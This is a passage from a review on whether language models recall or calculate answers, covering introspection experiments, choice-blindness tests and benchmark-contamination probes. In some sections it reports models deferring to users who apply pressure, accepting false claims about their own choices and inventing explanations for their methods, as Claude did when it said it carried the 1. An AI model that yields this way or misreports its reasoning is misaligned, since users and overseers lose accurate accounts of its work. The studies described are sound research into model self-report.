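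Schunn and colleagues also count the result against Logan's theory, because participants had no stored answer to 24 # 16 that could have raced against calculation. But the experiment forced people to choose between retrieval and calculation before they answered, and rewarded them for choosing retrieval. People may not make such a choice when they solve ordinary sums. In reply, Schunn and colleagues cite an earlier study by Reder, in which people took as long to answer a question directly as to choose a strategy and then answer.

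The judgment is very fast. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. The activity differed between successful retrievals and calculations within 180 to 280 milliseconds of the problem appearing. The nine participants who never retrieved a correct answer in time did not show this difference.

Familiarity also affects whether people say they recalled or calculated the answer to an ordinary sum. Adults report calculating more often when a sum appears in words, as "six + seven", than when it appears in digits. After Metcalfe had people practise some sums in words, such as "three + four" and "six + nine", they reported recalling the answer more often for unpractised sums made of the same words, such as "four + six". People who say they remembered an answer may be relying partly on how familiar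 the question looked.

### When reports lag behind the answers

*Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries* (Siegler and Stern, 1998) reports that children's response times revealed a change of strategy before the children reported it themselves. The children, German second graders, solved problems such as 18 + 7 − 7 in weekly sessions for eight weeks. A child can add 7 and then subtract it, or see that the sevens cancel and just say 18. Of the 39 children tested, 31 did not use this shortcut in the first session and continued in the study.

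*From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes how researchers identified the strategies children used. They filmed the children and asked them after each problem how they had solved it. If a child answered within 4 seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said they had not added or subtracted, the researchers recorded a shortcut. If the child answered just as fast and showed no sign of calculating, but claimed to have done the sum, they recorded an unconscious shortcut. They recorded a full calculation only if the answer took at least 8 seconds and the child's behaviour and words were consistent with calculating.

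Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they reported it. Their solution times fell suddenly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before their first unreported shortcut to under 3 seconds on the problem where they first used it. In four of the sessions, one group received only problems that the shortcut could solve. On the three problems before these children first reported the shortcut, they used it without saying so 80% of the time. Most children who got only such problems reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it, so they probably did not lack the words to describe it.

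"Unconscious" may be too strong a word, since a child could have noticed that the sevens cancel and still given the explanation a teacher would expect. But the children who claimed to have done the whole sum in under 3 seconds almost certainly had not. They described the standard method, as Claude did when it claimed to have carried the 1.

### Checking reports against other evidence

In *Telling Stories*, Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) found that changing the instructions could also change which strategies adults reported using for simple arithmetic. The instructions may have led people to solve the problems differently, or only to describe their methods differently. Response times can help distinguish these possibilities, because people who really switch from recall to counting should slow down, especially on larger problems.

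In 2007, Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol tried to tell recall from calculation without relying on people's own reports. They asked people to recognize the numbers from a problem after answering it. They expected a long calculation to weaken memory of those numbers more than recalling the answer would. Metcalfe found that switching from arithmetic to a memory task distorted the results. The measure also missed the effect of at least one factor known to change people's strategies.

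The better studies therefore check people's reports against their response times. A fast answer could come from recall, a shortcut or very fast counting, and a report could be wrong for any of the reasons above. Siegler and Stern could identify a false report only because they had the child's explanation, response time and video for the same problem.

### Why response times don't carry over to language models

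A person takes longer over a longer calculation, but a language model passes every token through the same number of layers. If it gives 13 as its immediate answer to 6 + 7, it does the same amount of computation whether it recalls or calculates the number. The delay a user sees depends on other things, such as server load and the length of the model's output. A model may write more steps for a harder problem, but those steps are part of the rationale that needs checking.

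A model's accuracy when it answers without written steps can partly substitute for response time. Accuracy should fall as the silent calculation gets longer, much as a child takes longer to count further, and it did for GPT-6 Astra on Subramani's chained questions. But like the problem-size effect, this drop can also come from poor memory. A model may fail on a harder question because it remembers the answer poorly, just as people may be slow to recall 9 × 8.

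Researchers can switch the operation in a question as easily for a model as for a person, but they usually can't control the model's earlier exposure to the question. Logan knew that each participant had seen each equation 72 times, while people outside an AI company rarely know how often a question appeared in a model's training data.

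## Do language models know where their answers came from?

The simplest way to find out whether a model retrieved an answer from memory would be to ask it, but its reply would be useful only if it depended on what happened inside the model when it produced the answer. The model can get information about that from the text so far, including its own earlier words, and from the activations it computed for that text, which remain available while it processes later tokens. An outsider can read the text just as well, so if the model has more information about a particular answer than an outsider does, the extra information has to come from the activations.

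### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. An annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to produce responses like the preferred ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used this task to test 50 annotators for choice blindness. Each judged 20 pairs. For four of them, Wu showed the annotator the rejected response on the next page, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked for their reasons.

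The annotators missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One picked a response that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it describes Lucifer as a planet. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the annotator wrote that the response was not the one they had chosen, so some annotators probably noticed a swap and said nothing. Nine who had reported no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

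Wu then gave fifteen language models 200 pairs of the same kind. Each model picked a response and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models went along with the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in between 4.1% and 33%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called a response unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after the experimenter said the model had preferred it.

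The models did much better than the annotators, but their choices and reasons were still in the conversation, whereas the annotators had to rely on memory. A model can correct the false statement by rereading the transcript, and any other model could do so equally well. The low acceptance rates are therefore evidence that the models read carefully, not that they know why they made their choices.

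In another version, the model's first turn gave only a label for its choice, with no reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. But only four of the fifteen models accepted it significantly more often than before. One accepted it less often, and six still caught it nearly every time. Wu concludes that some models had been comparing the statement with their own written reasons, while others went back to the two responses. Even a label records the choice, so this version still tests whether a model can read its earlier answer. A model that accepts the statement may also have noticed the mismatch but deferred to the user.

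Models often defer to users. Wu measured this separately by correctly telling the model which response it had chosen, saying that the other one was much better, and suggesting that it reconsider. The median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. Wu excluded two other models because a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false statement. A model that gives in may still have an accurate record of its first choice, so yielding is evidence about how firmly it holds to a choice rather than about choice blindness, which concerns whether it can tell what the choice was.

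### An answer labelled as the model's own

Models change an answer less often when the text presents it as theirs. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments mainly on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Gemma chose which of two latitudes was right for a city, received advice supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and then gave a final answer. The researchers either left its first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer contained no new information about the city.

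Gemma was not just copying the answer it was shown. In an easier task, it had to identify the even number in a pair, and the researchers sometimes presented the wrong answer as Gemma's own. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer.

The preference disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. The bias therefore depended on whom the prompt named as the answer's author, and there was no sign that Gemma recognized an answer as its own without being told. When a user asks for an explanation afterwards, the model is likely to be more confident in an answer already shown as its own, whether it remembered that answer or worked it out.

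### Swapping words while the model writes

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, by altering their output while they were still writing. It included none of the most capable commercial models. Each model answered 100 simple factual questions, such as how many days there are in a week. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced the word with an unrelated one, such as "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text.

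The benchmark measures whether the swap affected the model's predictions. The surprisal of a token x_t is

s_t = −ln p(x_t | x_<t)

where p is the probability that the model gave to this token after all the earlier ones. A token that the model was sure of has a surprisal near 0, and a less likely token has a higher one. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was higher than in an undisturbed answer to the same question, by between 0.06 and 0.54.

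Three of the 19 tested models judged the replies by majority vote. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies mentioned that a word was out of place. But fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been switched, and no model did so in more than 1.3% of its replies. The models that commented on the odd word usually gave an innocent explanation. When "Rowboat" appeared after its correct answer that a week has 7 days, Qwen2.5-72B apologized and said it had meant to say "That's all!". Other replies attributed the word to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

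These explanations are confabulations, much like the reasons people give for choosing a face they rejected. Cetoli describes the rise in surprisal as the model registering the intervention internally, but an odd word makes the following text harder to predict no matter who wrote it, which weakens this evidence. The test was also hard because the models had no warning that anyone might interfere, and the program kept replacing "the" in any comment they made about the problem, so one reply that mentioned a replacement came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

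### A secret choice that did not exist

In all these experiments, the model's choice or answer appeared in the text. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) kept the choice out of the text by giving two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and telling them to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". When later asked which one they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options.

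The model could not have made different choices in different runs before it was asked the question. A model with fixed weights computes the same activations whenever it processes the same text, and chance enters only when the program picks a token. Every run had the same instruction and the same "DONE", so the model was in the same state each time. If it then answered 3 in one run and 7 in another, the difference arose when it wrote the number.

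When the researcher instead stated a secret choice in the text, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9% when asked. After a model named its own choice in the text, it favoured that option about 99% of the time in later questions, and its explanations fitted that option too. Shkolnikov therefore warns against taking a later explanation as evidence of an earlier reason.

The argument covers only choices that vary by chance between runs, so it does not rule out answers that a model fixes before writing. For example, the average number of pages in Jack's books depends only on the question. In every run, a model could hold the answer, 160, in its activations before writing a word, whether it remembered the number or calculated it. It is still unclear whether the model could then report which it had done.

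### What Claude reports about its arithmetic

Anthropic's study of how Claude adds 36 and 59 is a rare case in which researchers know enough to check a model's explanation of how it got an answer. They found that Claude combined a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. They had also considered whether it had memorized large addition tables or used the longhand method taught in school, and found neither. Yet Claude said that it had carried the 1, which is a step in the longhand method.

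Claude was wrong about its method but right that it had worked the sum out, even if part of the work was a kind of table lookup. Its claims to have calculated the cosine of a large number had even less support, since the researchers found no sign of a calculation. So when a model says it calculated an answer, that is poor evidence that it did.

Anthropic also acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts. Finding a calculation is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work, so nobody could check many reports this way.

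### What would count as introspection

The arithmetic case is a single failure, so it does not show that models can never report on their own processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a genuine report. These could be applied, for example, to a model's statement that it remembered the answer 160.

- The report must be accurate, so the model really did remember the answer.
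- The report must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the model had calculated the answer.
- The information must reach the report internally. A model that notices it wrote no steps, and infers that it must have remembered, does not qualify.
- The model must have some internal representation of the fact that it remembered, rather than simply turning an impulse into words.

Grounding is the most important condition here. A model can truthfully say that it is a neural network without examining itself, because it learned this fact in training. Similarly, a model that always says it remembered the capital of France would usually be right, but its reports would not help anyone identify the times it reached the answer another way.

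Lindsey did not test the fourth condition directly. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) regard a condition of this kind as essential and argue that accurate reports alone can never establish it. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network exceeded a threshold. It would often be right, but few people would say it was monitoring itself.

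A simple detector would be enough for someone who only wants to know where an answer came from. But it would have to respond specifically to recall, and most of the positive results concern something else.

### Injecting a concept into the activations

To test grounding, Lindsey altered the activations of Claude models and asked what they noticed. To find a pattern for a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept. Lindsey then added these numbers to the activations at one layer while the model answered a new prompt. In this prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one.

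A response counted as a success only if it reported detecting something, named the right concept, and reported the detection before using the concept's word. Without the last rule, a model could infer a concept such as dust from what it had already written. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so they were not guessing.

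The other 80% of trials included some odd failures. After an injection of "ocean", the model said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. At high injection strengths, it talked about the concept without noticing anything unusual, or produced garbled text.

Lindsey ruled out some simple explanations. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so they had not just made it more agreeable. Random patterns had an effect only at greater strength, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the models could name the concept and repeat the sentence exactly far more often than chance, so the injection had not simply replaced the text they were reading.

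Whether a model reports an injected concept depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 responses hinted at the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a prompt similar to Lindsey's original one and tells the model that half the trials contain an injected thought. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Signs of detection appeared in the middle of the network and faded in the last layers. A model's denial may therefore reflect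 how it learned to talk about itself rather than a lack of information.

The Qwen model also had some information about what the concept was. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used nine concepts and measured how much the model's answers narrowed them down. The answers carried 1.05 bits of information with the document and 0.61 bits without it. Perfect answers would carry about 3.2 bits if the nine concepts were equally common, so the model was well above chance but often wrong.

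### Whether models detect injections or just oddity

A model that seems to detect an injection may only be detecting that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's design, the trials with an injection were also the only trials with something unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. A model that could detect interference with its activations should not mistake these trials for injections.

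Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter their activations, so they used open-weight models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original result when they had to choose between an injection and nothing, but both classified many of the "obsessed" prompts as injections. When the researchers added an option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed with three options.

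*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) draws a more favourable conclusion from its evidence. The model had to say whether a disturbance had occurred and where in the text. The study found internal components that affected whether the model reported a disturbance, and others that affected which position it named. It argues that, before answering, the model processes information about its internal state and regulates what it says about that state. Asking for the position makes this a better test than a yes-or-no question, because the model could not name the position from a general sense of oddity alone. The test does not directly answer the objection about prompts, since a detector of odd activations could also locate the oddity.

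The dispute is partly about what counts as introspection. The more serious difficulty for telling recall from calculation is that both are ordinary processing. An injected concept stands out because it doesn't belong in the conversation, but a model's activations are normal whether it recalls that 12 × 80 is 960 or calculates it. A model could be excellent at detecting injections and still be unable to tell whether it had recalled or calculated an answer.

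### Prefilled words

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary answers and resembles the card trick with the faces. Some systems let a user write part of the model's reply, which developers call prefilling. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then prefilled its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey next asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident.

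The model could have worked this out from the text, since "bread" made little sense as a response to the sentence. The researcher therefore repeated the test with the same text, but added the concept of bread to the model's activations for the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model now often accepted the word as its own. Injecting a different concept did not have this effect, and neither did injecting bread after the prefilled word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker or absent in the other models.

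This is the best evidence that a model's report about its own output can depend on earlier activations as well as the text. The model could have done this without storing anything like a decision to say "bread". Lindsey suggests that it may compare a word with what it had been about to say, estimate afresh what it would have said, or do something in between. The effect peaked at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

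After accepting the planted word, however, the model made up a reason for having thought of bread. Its claim to have intended the word was grounded in its activations, although the researcher had put the intention there, but its explanation was not grounded in anything. A model could similarly be right that an answer was its own and still give a false account of how it reached that answer.

### Models trained to describe themselves

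Training can improve self-reports. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. As Singh and colleagues describe the results, each model predicted itself better than another model could with the same information. This meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard of beating an outsider. But the model might work out what it would answer and then describe that answer. It could then have information that the outsider lacks without knowing how it reached the answer. Lindsey also cites work by Song and colleagues, who found no advantage beyond what one would expect given that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model.

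Singh and colleagues call *Self-interpretability* (Plunkett et al., 2025) the most carefully controlled positive study of this kind. Its design resembles that of the study in which people chose homes and then said how much each feature had mattered. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which of two condos or refrigerators to buy. For each person, they drew random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of the options. The models saw 5,000 example choices based on these weights but never the weights themselves. The models then had to say how heavily they weighed each feature.

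The researchers estimated the weights that drove the models' choices and compared them with the models' reports. They then trained the models a second time, on examples of accurate reports, and tested them on kinds of choice the examples had not covered. The figures Singh and colleagues give are correlations.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights learned | 0.84 | 0.87 |
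| Reports and actual weights, before training in self-report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports and actual weights, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Guesses by models without any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Common beliefs about condos cannot explain these results, because the weights were random and the untrained models could not guess them. The models also could not have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because the researchers asked for choices and reports in separate conversations. Training in self-report also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

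Plunkett and colleagues themselves say the reports may have been a kind of recall. While learning to choose, a model may also have stored the fact that it gives a lot of weight to, say, ceiling height, and later retrieved this fact without examining how it makes choices. The report would still be accurate. Such a fact can describe a lasting habit, but not what happened in a single answer.

One way to test this is to compare what happens inside a model when it makes a choice with what happens when it reports on that choice. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) made this comparison in a similar but restricted setting. After long training on a decision task, some models began to report their learned preferences accurately, though they had not been trained to report on themselves. The study estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the decisions and to the reports.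 The two patterns of contribution were significantly more alike in models that reported accurately than in models that did not. The representations of the preferences also moved to earlier layers during training, perhaps because the parts of the network that put information into words could use them there.

This is a promising way to check a report because the researcher doesn't need to interpret it. Such an overlap is hard to explain if the model was only repeating a separate stored fact. So far the evidence concerns lasting preferences, as in the study by Plunkett and colleagues.

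### Asking whether an answer was recalled or calculated

Very few studies, if any, seem to ask a language model whether it recalled or calculated an answer and then check its reply against its internal computation. Two lines of work come close. In one, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) alters part of a model's computation and asks the model whether anything changed, how sure it is, where the change was, what kind of thing changed, and what it lost as a result. These questions are about damage to the computation rather than the origin of an answer, but the same approach could be used for recall.

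The other study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), concerns cases where a text contradicts what a model has learned. For example, a model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris and then read a passage that says it is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each answer was represented across the model's layers and sorted the results into three groups. They then gave the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the group for new cases. Two models were right between 42% and 54% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that models can introspect on their beliefs.

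Singh and colleagues tested whether simple classifiers could do as well as the models when trained only on representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", taken from before the first layer. The classifiers received neither the passage nor any later activations, yet they were right between 48% and 57% of the time and matched or beat the models in every comparison. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on something as simple as how common each name is. Models recall common facts better, and a passage that contradicts those facts is presumably less likely to change their answers. Similarly, the women who had never seen the job applicant's file matched its readers by relying on general beliefs.

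Asking a model directly whether it recalled an answer would raise the same difficulty. Anyone can guess that a model remembers 6 × 7 and has to work out 4,837 × 291. A model could make the same guess about itself, and it would often be right without having observed how it got the answer. It could also judge by how familiar a question seems. Anthropic found that Claude declines by default to answer questions about people, and that a signal for familiar names switches this default off. When the researchers activated the signal artificially, Claude said that an unknown person called Michael Batkin played chess. The same error can occur without intervention when Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. The signal switches on, and Claude makes up an answer.

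According to Lindsey, this recognition appears to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve the facts. A model's statement that it remembers an answer might therefore reflect only the familiarity of the question, just as some people chose to retrieve an answer to 24 # 16 because they had often seen 24 × 16.

A fair test would need questions that give no such clues. Researchers could train one copy of a model on certain questions and their answers, leave them out of another copy's training, and ask both copies how they got their answers. Because both copies would get the same questions, a difference in their reports would have to come from the training. Even then, the first copy might be reporting only that it recognized the question, and a model can recognize a question and still work out the answer.

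## Has the model seen the question and its answer before?

Researchers outside AI companies usually have to infer from indirect signs whether a model has seen a question before. The tests they use, called contamination probes, differ in what they look for and how much access they need.

| Probe | Sign of exposure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the training data | The data contain the question or something close to it | The training data |
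| Probability of the text | The model finds the exact wording unusually predictable | Token probabilities |
| Completion | The model can finish the question from its opening | Written output |
| Option guessing | The model can restore a hidden answer option | Written output |
| Added examples (CoDeC) | Other texts from the same collection lower the model's confidence | Token probabilities |

### Searching the training data

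A developer can search its own training data for the test questions. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a compact language model and one way to do this search. The developers looked for runs of five words that a test question shared with a training document, gave more weight to rare runs, and compared the answers as well as the questions. They also searched by meaning in the data for fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, to catch reworded questions. They counted a match only if the training example tested the same thing as the test question, since two questions can share a topic without one revealing the answer to the other.

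Outsiders sometimes search the web instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked up 513 questions from MMLU. They flagged 13.8% of them because the top results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word runs. But a company may have filtered a page that the search finds out of its training data, or trained on one that the search misses. Reddy M and Karmakar also say that finding a question online does not prove that a model memorized it.

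### Unusually predictable text

Training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text, so low average surprisal can be a sign of exposure. But simple or repetitive text also has low surprisal. One correction, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens, on the theory that even these will be fairly probable in a text the model has seen. Another, the zlib ratio, adjusts for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. A separate method compares the published order of a test's questions with shuffled orders, because a model trained on the original file may give the published order a higher probability.

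*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) compared several probes on 13 models with public training data. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen training collection above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.0. Average surprisal reached 0.76, Min-K% 0.79 and the zlib ratio 0.90.

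These figures are for whole collections of text, where weak signals add up, so single questions are harder to judge. According to *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026), recent evidence suggests that probability signals also become much less informative at the scale of a model's main training, when the model may see a given text only once.

### Completing a question from its opening

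The best-known case of suspected contamination concerns Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba that did very well on mathematics tests. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the models only the opening of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and had them continue the text. One problem is to find how many integers n above 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only the first few words, which mention neither 2^24 nor powers, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with a different question about divisors.

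The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, completed the wording exactly and how often it gave the right answer. LiveMathBench is a newer set of problems, and the table uses its May 2025 version.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered | Llama 3.1 8B completed | Llama 3.1 8B answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
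| LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model completed 39.2% of the problems and correctly answered 41.2%. If the wording were easy to guess, Llama should have managed this too. On AIME, an American math competition, Qwen completed 20% of the 2024 problems from their first 60% but none of the 2025 problems, although each year has only 30 problems. These results are strong evidence that Qwen's training data included many of the older problems.

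However, a problem's age alone does not explain the pattern. MinervaMath has been public since 2022, yet Qwen completed only 0.4% of its problems from memory.

The results also don't show how Qwen got its answers. It clearly recalled the wording of the problems, since the missing 40% of a question can't be worked out from the rest. But once it had written out the whole question, it could have reasoned its way to the answer. Wu and colleagues found that its responses contained coherent steps and even Python code, though the code was never run. They suspect that the training data included worked solutions, in which case Qwen may have recalled the steps too. The completion test cannot distinguish a recalled solution from a new solution to a recalled question.

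### Random rewards that raised Qwen's scores

The suspicion that a model has seen the questions before matters for reinforcement learning, a popular way to improve reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program rewards some of the attempts, normally the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded kind of output more likely. Several studies found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Llama gained little from such rewards or got worse.

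Wu and colleagues considered whether Qwen might be so good at mathematics that almost any training brings the ability out, or whether the rewards might be bringing out stored answers. To find out, they generated new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, which could not have been in the training data, and trained Qwen on sets of 5-step and 10-step problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding the worse answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

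They also explain how random rewards could favour stored answers. The training algorithm limits how far an update can move a token's probability, in their example to within 20% of its old value. If a model already gives a token a probability of 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push the probability both up and down, but only the lower limit takes effect, so on average the probability rises and answers the model already strongly favours become even more likely.

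Qwen's base model did much worse on MATH-500 when the researchers presented problems in the official chat format. Much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to the score it had without that format.

The experiment makes contamination the more likely explanation, but the two tests also differ in other ways. Long decimal arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses only on the arithmetic. Still, a higher MATH-500 score for Qwen2.5 is poor evidence that reinforcement learning improved its reasoning. Wu and colleagues recommend testing on uncontaminated problems and with several model families. The results don't count against reinforcement learning itself, since Qwen trained with correct rewards did better on the new arithmetic than the best of 16 attempts by the original model.

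### Guessing a hidden option

Researchers can hide one wrong option in a multiple-choice question, tell the model which option is correct, and ask it to restore the missing text. Knowing the subject helps with the right answer but does little to help with the exact wording of a wrong one. Reddy M and Karmakar ran this test on their 513 MMLU questions with six models. On average, the models restored 14.2% of the options exactly, and 45.8% of their guesses shared at least half the words with the original. In a second task, the models restored a word missing from the question 47.4% of the time.

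Reddy M and Karmakar combine the partial matches and the missing words, and conclude that the models had memorized most of the questions. This conclusion is too strong. A fluent reader can often supply a missing word without having seen the sentence, so comparing the models with random picks from a vocabulary makes their success look much more remarkable than it is. Some options can also be guessed, such as 200 if a question about Jack's books offered 80, 120, 160 and a hidden number.

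The figures for DeepSeek-R1 look like a measurement fault. The model restored no option or word exactly but had the most partial matches, and it answered only 29% of a separate set of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely above chance. The other five models had exact-match rates of 13.1% to 21.4%, which are better evidence of exposure, especially where the hidden option was long.

### Adding examples from the same collection

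CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, is the probe that Zawalski and colleagues proposed. It measures how well a model predicts a text, then puts another text from the same collection in front and measures again. With an unfamiliar collection, the added example usually helps by showing the model the style and vocabulary to expect. A model that trained on the collection already knows these, and the extra text can disturb its recall of the exact wording. For a text x, CoDeC calculates

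Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after the example − average log-probability of x alone

where both averages are over the tokens of x. The collection's score is the percentage of texts for which Δ(x) is below zero.

Suppose a model gives the question about Jack's books an average log-probability of −2.0 when the question appears alone and −1.7 when it follows another word problem from the same collection. The added problem raised the log-probability by 0.3, so the question does not count towards the score. Suppose another model gives the same question −0.4 alone and −0.6 after the added problem. The log-probability fell by 0.2, so the question counts as a sign of contamination. If this happens for 850 of the 1,000 questions in the collection, the second model's score is 85%.

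Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning and those between 60% and 80% as ambiguous. In their comparison of probes, CoDeC had an AUROC of 0.999. Training a model on reworded copies of a test also raised its CoDeC score on the original, which gives CoDeC an advantage over probes that depend on exact wording. CoDeC failed on GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored above 99% on everything because its training for chat and reasoning had made it poor at continuing ordinary text.

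CoDeC seems to detect familiarity with a type of text, so a high score does not show that a model has seen a particular question. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its score also became high for MMLU questions it had not seen.

An independent audit supports this reading. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied CoDeC to text that four models had trained on and to held-out text from the same sources. CoDeC flagged all the text of both kinds, so it was right half the time. Its near-perfect AUROC came from the easier task of telling training collections apart from quite different ones. Across all the tests, CoDeC and two other methods gave the right result in 201 of 335 cases. One of the other methods gave 28 correct results out of 32 on the held-out text, but it needs a comparison set that closely resembles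 the suspect one and that the model has certainly not seen. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC to compare models, not to certify that a test is clean.

Researchers can easily read too much into the score. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) reported that the model Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% on MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, and 28.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. An older model, whose training data predate both collections, scored 14.9% on MATH and 1.3% on GSM8K. The researchers concluded that much of the MATH test set is "solvable by recall". The gap between the models suggests some exposure to the questions, or at least a lot of training on similar problems. But 45.9% is below the ambiguous range, and a question counts towards the score whenever an added example makes the text less predictable. That can happen even if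 the model hasn't stored the answer, and a model that has stored the answer may not use it.

### Tracing single words of a rationale

A model can also reproduce small pieces of its training data while it writes a rationale. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed STIM, a method to estimate this for each token. They used OLMo 2, an open model, because they could count how often any phrase occurs in its training data.

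At each point in a rationale, STIM takes the model's 20 most probable tokens. It ranks them by probability and again by how often each one follows the preceding words in the training data. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, so a score near 1 means that they nearly match. Two other scores use the same method, but count how often each token occurs together with influential words from the question or from the model's earlier output.

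In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" occurred in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The score for the immediately preceding words was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the earlier output and 0.03 for the question. The model probably continued a common phrase instead of counting.

Li and colleagues report that such local patterns lead to up to 67% of wrong tokens. The figure doesn't support that claim, because they attribute every wrong token to whichever of the three scores is highest, even if all three are low, so the shares always add up to 100%. Better evidence is that the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token picked at random.

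On ordinary problems, correct steps had higher scores than wrong ones, but on problems with unusual numbers or formats, wrong steps had higher scores. Relying on common patterns apparently helps when a problem is familiar and leads to errors when it isn't.

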